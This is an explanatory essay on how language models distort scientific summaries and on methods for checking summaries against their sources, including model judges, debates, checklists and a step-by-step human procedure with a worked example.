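*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), a pilot study, tested prompts that repeated one or two key sentences from an abstract. Repeating one sentence made the summaries share more words with the abstract, and repeating two had a larger effect. A user could repeat the sentences that state a paper's conditions, but shared words are weak evidence that a summary keeps those conditions.

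Hagar and colleagues found fewer errors in answers from NotebookLM, which cites source passages, than in answers from two other chatbots, but the sample was too small to show that the citations made the difference. None of these experiments tested whether asking for a list of limitations keeps caveats in a summary, or whether listing an author's claims separately from the objections discussed prevents attribution loss. The closest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that fixed headings made summaries of debates represent the speakers more evenly.

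Peters and Chin-Yee proposed a different remedy but did not test it. Developers could program a chatbot to alter users' requests behind the scenes so that they always ask for scientific results in the past tense. This would almost certainly improve the chatbot's score under their coding, which in practice mostly detects the present tense. A convincing test would therefore need another measure, such as whether readers apply the finding to fewer people.

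The past tense would also suit some texts badly. A mathematical theorem or a philosophical argument doesn't report what happened in a sample, and "the argument showed" is no narrower than "the argument shows". If researchers deliberately stated a general conclusion in the present tense, putting it in the past tense would make the summary narrower than the paper.

### Temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee recommended temperature 0 for important summaries. In their study, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 had such a conclusion, about 19% would at temperature 0.

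In contrast, Belem and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 increased certainty distortion for every model, by 9–20%, with the largest increase for LLaMA 3.3. Most of the additional changes made claims more certain. The main experiments used a temperature of 1 and chose each word from only the most likely options, which together had 90% of the probability.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
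|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 | 0, 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Task | Summarizing abstracts | Rewriting single findings | Summarizing several kinds of text |
| Measure | Generics, tense and recommendations | Change in certainty | Faithfulness, as rated by people |
| Effect of 0 | Fewer generalized conclusions | More distortion | Almost none |

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Whether always picking the most likely word helps or hurts depends on whether that word is faithful to the source. After a past-tense abstract, the most likely verb might be "reduced", which would score well under the 2025 coding. The most likely replacement for "provide evidence" might be "show", which the 2026 judge would count as an increase in certainty. The same summary could therefore score better on the first measure and worse on the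 second. This is only a possible explanation, because neither study scored the same summaries both ways.

The 2025 result is also based on few summaries. Only 400 of the 4,300 summaries of abstracts used temperature 0, enough for two summaries of each of the 200 abstracts. That is too few to show how all ten models would respond to the setting.

Other evidence suggests that temperature often matters little. In Liu and colleagues' study, the human summary won on faithfulness 68% of the time at temperature 0 and 69% at both 0.3 and 0.7. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models' scores for how closely answers matched a reference or the supplied text changed by at most 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, a small older model, whose score on one set of questions fell from 0.60 to 0.47 as the temperature rose.

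Setting the temperature to 0 helps when comparing prompts because it removes most of the random variation between runs, but it doesn't reliably make summaries more faithful.

### Choosing a model

Peters and Chin-Yee also recommended Claude, or older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, for summarizing science. Their results supported this advice, but Claude did not consistently do better in later studies that used other measures. In every row of this table, a lower figure is better.

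| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized summaries of medical abstracts, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31% | ChatGPT-4o: 65% |
| Changed certainty in news versions, spring 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 74.8% | GPT-5.4 nano: 44.3% |
| Materially distorted conclusions in research reports, autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 52% | GPT Sol 5.6: 27% |
| Authors' claims softened in revisions for peer review, autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 12% | GPT-6-Astra: 38% |

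Claude did better in the first and last rows, and OpenAI's models did better in the other two. A model that rarely changes the tense may still strengthen a verb, and one that avoids overstatement may add doubts that aren't in the paper. The best choice of model depends on which error would do the most harm.

Choosing a model by company is also unreliable, because models from the same company can perform differently. With the plain prompt, each newer Claude version in the 2025 study generalized more often than the one before. In 2026, the larger Claude Opus 4.7 did better at news rewriting than Claude Haiku 4.5.

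A model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it changes certainty either. Belem and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, which is between GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 in size. It changed the certainty of 39.5% of the news versions and 11.1% of the X-ray paraphrases, both lower rates than those of the other two models. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, so its judgments might have been biased toward its own writing, but an older scoring model ranked the three in the same order.

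A ranking of models can depend on the prompt, even for a single measure. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek produced 46 generalized summaries and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40. With the accuracy prompt, DeepSeek produced 87. Someone choosing a model now would learn more from testing two current models on the same few papers, with the prompt they intend to use, than from any ranking of older versions.

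### An example prompt

This prompt combines instructions from the experiments with some that they did not test. It assumes that the user has supplied the whole paper.

> Summarize this paper in about 200 words.
>
> A. Preserve its meaning and its degree of certainty. Do not make any claim stronger or weaker.
>
> B. With each result, state the conditions in which the authors found it, including whom or what they studied, for how long and compared with what. Do not generalize further.
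>
> C. Before writing, list the three to five main claims and the evidence for each.
>
> D. Quote the sentence that states each main claim.
>
> E. After the summary, list the limitations that the authors mention.
>
> F. List separately any objections or other people's views that the authors discuss. Say who holds each view and how the authors reply.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Similar wording reduced changes in certainty in single findings, but about 40% still changed |
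| B | Similar wording, with other instructions, helped in research reports when the model had the full documents |
| C | Possibly a slight gain in faithfulness, as rated by people |
| D | Untested for summaries of papers in these experiments |
| E | Untested in these experiments |
| F | Untested in these experiments |

The combination is also untested, and one instruction could weaken another. For example, a model that has to fit every condition into 200 words might drop a claim. The prompt leaves out general requests to be careful or accurate, because such requests made some older models broaden claims and a recent one add doubts.

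For an essay without experiments, part B should require the author's assumptions instead. A summary of Dickens's post on AI alignment would then have to include "on the current trajectory" next to the 25% estimate.

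## Checking a summary against its source

None of these prompts eliminated the errors, so anyone who plans to cite or act on a summary still has to check it. Comparing a summary with its source takes the least effort with automatic scores, but they are bad at detecting a dropped hedge or a view attributed to the wrong person.

### Scores based on similar words

ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words that two texts share. If the source is "The drug is not safe," the summary "The drug is safe" shares two of its three word pairs with the source, while the fair paraphrase "This medicine is dangerous" shares none. BERTScore is less literal because it matches each word with the word closest in meaning in the other text. But it can miss an opinion attributed to the wrong speaker, because the words still have close matches in the source.

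The doughnut debate that Cunningham and colleagues invented for John, Paul and Ringo illustrates both problems.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both ordinary scores rank the fair paraphrase last, and the speaker-by-speaker score puts it only slightly above the two faulty summaries. It seems to matter little which model extracts each speaker's views, since scores based on four different models correlated at 0.74 or higher. But the method needs a list of speakers, which a debate transcript supplies. With an essay, someone first has to work out who holds which view.

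Older classifiers that rate how certain a sentence sounds also miss dropped hedges, because they score almost every sentence as certain. Belem and colleagues instead used a side-by-side judge, whose rank correlation with human ratings was 0.16 higher than that of the best of these classifiers.

### Checking one claim at a time

A more reliable approach is to split the summary into single claims, find the source passage for each, and check whether the two match in how strong the claim is, where it applies and who holds it.

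Splitting a text into claims can itself cause an error. If a checker shortens "Critics say the vote was rigged" to "The vote was rigged", it drops the attribution before the comparison starts. Singha Roy and colleagues try to avoid this by having the model keep each claim's direction, confidence, scope and qualifications when it extracts the claim from a report.

Stopping at the first supporting passage is also risky. One AI-written report in their study concluded that generating images from tokens, as language models generate text, looked more promising than diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion. A paper on Emu3, a token-based model, supports this with a human evaluation in which Emu3 beat the diffusion model SDXL. But in a table in the same paper, Emu3 scores lower than SDXL on the GenEval benchmark. Someone who found only the human evaluation would accept the claim.

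Singha Roy and colleagues run a separate search for counterevidence to prevent this. They then group the evidence by topic, so that the judge compares findings about performance with other findings about performance. A simple count of supporting and opposing documents would miss cases where one paper does both.

The comparison should also run in both directions. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, a judge looks for each fact from a model's conclusion in the medical review's abstract and plain-language summary, to find unsupported claims. The judge also looks for each fact from the review authors' conclusions in the model's text, to find what the model left out.

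### Linking sentences to the source

Software can do some of the searching. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to link summary sentences to source sentences for analysts, who must know where each piece of information came from. The work dates from a 2023 workshop and used GPT-3.5. For each summary sentence, a program selected the three source sentences closest in meaning, and three people then judged whether those sentences supported or contradicted the summary.

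The team compared summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote from the whole text with summaries in which a program first picked out key sentences and GPT-3.5 only paraphrased them. On news articles, the raters marked contradictions in 13.3% of their judgments of the whole-text summaries and 5.6% of their judgments of the paraphrased extracts. On posts and articles about disasters, the figure was 8.9% for both.

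These results favor extracting sentences first, but the test was small, with 30 summary sentences of each kind per collection. It was also easier for the paraphrased extracts, because the program searched only the extract for links, and the three sentences it selected were often more than half of the extract.

Many of the contradictions arose because the program had linked the summary to the wrong passage, often one about a different date or a related topic. Others were real errors in the summaries. One summary changed a "likely" network break-in to "highly likely", and another described one of four alleged masterminds of a terrorist attack as "the" mastermind. A link can save the reader from searching, but the reader still has to compare the wording and read the surrounding text.

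### Model judges

Ramnath and colleagues tested whether four models could find the errors that people had marked in summaries of conversations. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed summaries it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
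| Viewpoint distortion (a statement becomes fact) | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Wrong linking of details | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Missed turn | 82.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 54.8 |

Of the four judges, only GPT-5 was much good at detecting when a summary presented someone's statement as fact. All four performed close to chance on changed meaning, the category closest to a lost hedge because it includes exaggeration. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges accepted changes that the study's fairly strict annotators did not. If so, the judges may have detected some of these changes without reporting them, but a reader checking for a dropped "may" needs them reported.

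The judges may be more useful for flagging suspect sentences than for grading whole summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 76% on viewpoint distortion for single sentences but only 57% for whole summaries, probably because one wrongly flagged sentence makes a sound summary count as flawed.

Describing the error types in the prompt helped only a little. Compared with a basic prompt about contradictions and added information, it raised three judges' accuracy at detecting any invented or altered content by one to three points, but lowered Llama's by about three.

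Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, used a longer list of 30 questions, six of them about certainty. Three of those six ask, in substance:

- Does the summary leave out hedges such as "may" or "suggests", and so overstate a conclusion?
- Does it turn a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact?
- Do words such as "likely" and "possible" keep the strength they had in the source?

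Only the last of these would also catch a summary that is too cautious. The other three certainty questions wouldn't reliably catch one either, which is a weakness because some GPT models now add doubts that aren't in the source.

The judge scored each summary from 1 to 10 on every question, and a small program, trained on English summaries that people had labelled, turned the scores into a verdict. With Qwen3 235B as the judge, balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight other languages averaged 74.9%, compared with 70.1% when the model gave a verdict directly. Two earlier checklist methods reached 71.5% and 72.0%.

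The gain almost vanished with another judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Its published figures average 74.5% for a simple verdict and 74.8% for the full method. A checklist may mainly help judges that do poorly without one.

### Debates between models

A second model's review can help, but the position the reviewers start from seems to matter. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), four copies of Llama 3 70B debated whether a summary was faithful. The team told two copies to start from the belief that it was and two from the belief that it wasn't, regardless of what the model would have concluded alone. The copies argued for up to three rounds, and if they still disagreed, further copies acted as judges.

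| Method (balanced accuracy) | Meetings | Interviews | CNN news | BBC news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.2 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Debate without assigned views | 69.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 |
| Debate with assigned views | 75.1 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 |

Debate with assigned views was better than one model by 7 to 10 points. Without assigned views, it was clearly better on only one of the four collections. Koupaee and colleagues had noticed that a model that missed an error could often explain what was wrong once they told it that the summary was unfaithful. The debates found more errors but also raised more false alarms. Llama 3 is an old model, and a debate might add less to a current one.

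The team also found that some sentences can't be clearly judged faithful or unfaithful. Linguists and other experts reviewed 770 sentences from summaries of meetings and labelled 131 (17%) ambiguous, meaning that one reasonable interpretation was faithful to the source and another was not. In an example from the news, a summary referred to "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both, or that the remark in the summary came after both his comments on climate change and Brexit itself. When the team removed the ambiguous sentences, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels more closely.

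The label "ambiguous" can understate a summary's error. In another of the paper's examples, an article reported good evidence that medical cannabis helps with chronic pain and several other problems, but little or none for conditions such as depression and epilepsy. The summary said only that there was little or no convincing evidence that the drug works. The paper classes this as ambiguous because the phrase could refer to either group of conditions. But most readers will take it to mean that cannabis doesn't work for anything, so the summary has lost a scope condition.

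### Checklists and false alarms

A stricter checklist catches more flawed summaries but also fails more sound ones. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* measured this tradeoff with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. A text passed only if it met every item. Human annotators had already decided which texts were sound.

| Items on the checklist | Conversations: sound passed | Conversations: flawed caught | Answers and news: sound passed | Answers and news: flawed caught |
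|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a general verdict) | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On the answers and news summaries, when the checklist grew from three items to ten, the judge failed almost half of the sound texts it had passed before and caught only slightly more flawed ones. Small mistakes by the judge add up when a text must pass every item. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of sound summaries on each of ten items, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) will pass. When the judge read the same ten items as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75% of the sound texts passed.

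One checklist item ruled out inferences and generalizations that the source did not directly support. More than half of the sound answers to questions failed this item. One of them said that Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down from the post. The annotators accepted this causal claim, but the judge using the checklist did not.

Whether this is a false alarm depends on the standard. The annotators seem to have tolerated some changes that matter in a summary of research. After Claude Opus 5.5 studied 48 of their verdicts, it rewrote the checklist to allow moderate strengthening or softening of hedges. Belem and colleagues would count many such changes as certainty distortion. Some of the "sound" texts that failed the stricter checklist may therefore have had faults that a careful reader would want to catch.

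The researchers also had Opus improve its own checklists. Opus first revised a checklist for conversation summaries after seeing 46 human verdicts, and 40 of 51 sound summaries (78.4%) passed the revised version. The researchers then asked it to review that version for ambiguities and gaps. After one round of review, only 28 of the 51 (54.9%) passed.

In that round, Opus added three items covering plans that changed during the conversation, misleading omissions, and hypotheticals, jokes or reported speech presented as real events or as the speaker's own position. But it also tightened several existing items, for example by removing an allowance for loose phrasing. The study did not test the additions separately, so it doesn't show that asking about hypotheticals and reported speech causes false alarms.

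After a second round of review, the list caught 42 of the 49 flawed summaries, up from 40, but ten more sound summaries failed, leaving 30 that passed.

The extra false warnings are a bigger problem when most summaries are sound. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are flawed. If the rates for each list stayed the same, the original list would flag about 16 flawed summaries and 17 sound ones. The list after two rounds would flag about 17 flawed summaries and 33 sound ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. This may be acceptable if a person only has to recheck one sentence for each warning, but not if software automatically rejects every flagged summary.

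Human verdicts improved the checklists more reliably than the model's own review did. On the answers and news summaries, learning from the 48 verdicts raised the share of sound texts that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of flawed texts caught fell only from 91.1% to 89.3%. Someone writing a checklist for research papers should therefore try it on a few summaries they have already checked by hand, including some sound ones.

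### Human checkers

People disagree about these errors too. In the study by B and colleagues, one analyst marked 16 contradictions in summaries of cybersecurity reports, another marked 3 and a third marked none. Three cybersecurity experts marked 1, 2 and 14. Many of these marks concerned passages on related topics, so the raters may have disagreed mainly about what counts as a contradiction. But expertise also helped, since the experts identified two invented claims and the analysts identified only one of them.

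Text that paraphrases its sources takes longer to check than text that quotes them. B and colleagues cite work by Worledge and colleagues, who compared answers ranging from plain quotations to free rewriting. People found the more freely written answers up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information in them.

It makes sense to ask the author to review a summary, since the author knows which objections the text rejects. But authors can miss errors too. One author corrected SummaryBot but overlooked a changed forecast date.

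### A procedure for a long argument

This procedure is for a person with the source open. A model can help with steps 3 and 4 by suggesting passages for the person to read.

1. Before reading the summary, note the source's main conclusions, their hedges and conditions, and who holds each objection. This step rests on reasoning. A flawed summary can distort a reader's memory of the source, so it is safer to take notes first.
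2. Split the summary into single claims, keeping the hedge, conditions and owner of each. This also rests on reasoning. Singha Roy and colleagues split claims this way but did not compare it with simpler methods.
3. Find the passage behind each claim and read the text around it. There is a little evidence for looking at several passages, because B and colleagues' raters found better support when the program offered three sentences instead of one.
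4. Look for a passage that limits or contradicts the claim. The debates provide some evidence for this, since models found more errors when some of them had to argue that the summary was unfaithful. Nobody in these studies tested it on people.
5. Compare the strength, conditions and owner separately. Belem and colleagues' tests support comparing certainty side by side, and the rest is reasoning.
6. Go back to the notes and look for each item in the summary. An omission matters if it would lead a reader to a conclusion that the author rejects. This step rests on reasoning.
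7. Rewrite any sentence that has both a faithful and an unfaithful interpretation. This rests on reasoning too, because a reader can't know which one the writer meant.

None of these studies tested the whole procedure. A reader who doesn't have time for all of it should first check the opening sentence and any claim they plan to cite.

The following paragraph is constructed:

> Some developers plan to use one AI system to monitor another. If both had the same training, the monitor might have the same blind spots. But in our tests on short coding tasks, the monitor caught most of the faults we had planted, so critics go too far when they conclude that monitoring is useless. We don't know how well the monitor would do on tasks that take days.

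So is this summary of it:

> AI monitors have the same blind spots as the systems they monitor. Monitoring is useless, although monitors catch most faults in code.

| Claim in the summary | Strength | Conditions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors have the same blind spots | "Might" is missing | "If both had the same training" is missing | The authors, as in the source |
| Monitoring is useless | Unchanged | Unchanged | Critics hold this view, but the summary states it as fact |
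| Monitors catch most faults in code | Unchanged | The tests, the short tasks and the planted faults are missing | The authors, as in the source |

"Monitoring is useless" appears word for word in the source, so a search for matching text would not flag it. The checker finds the mistake at step 4, because the authors reject the claim in the same sentence. At step 6, the checker finds that the summary also omits the uncertainty about longer tasks.

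A corrected version can leave out the blind spots altogether, since dropping the whole point is safer than keeping it without its conditions:

> In the authors' tests, a monitor caught most planted faults in short coding tasks, so they reject the claim that monitoring is useless. They don't know whether the result holds for long tasks.
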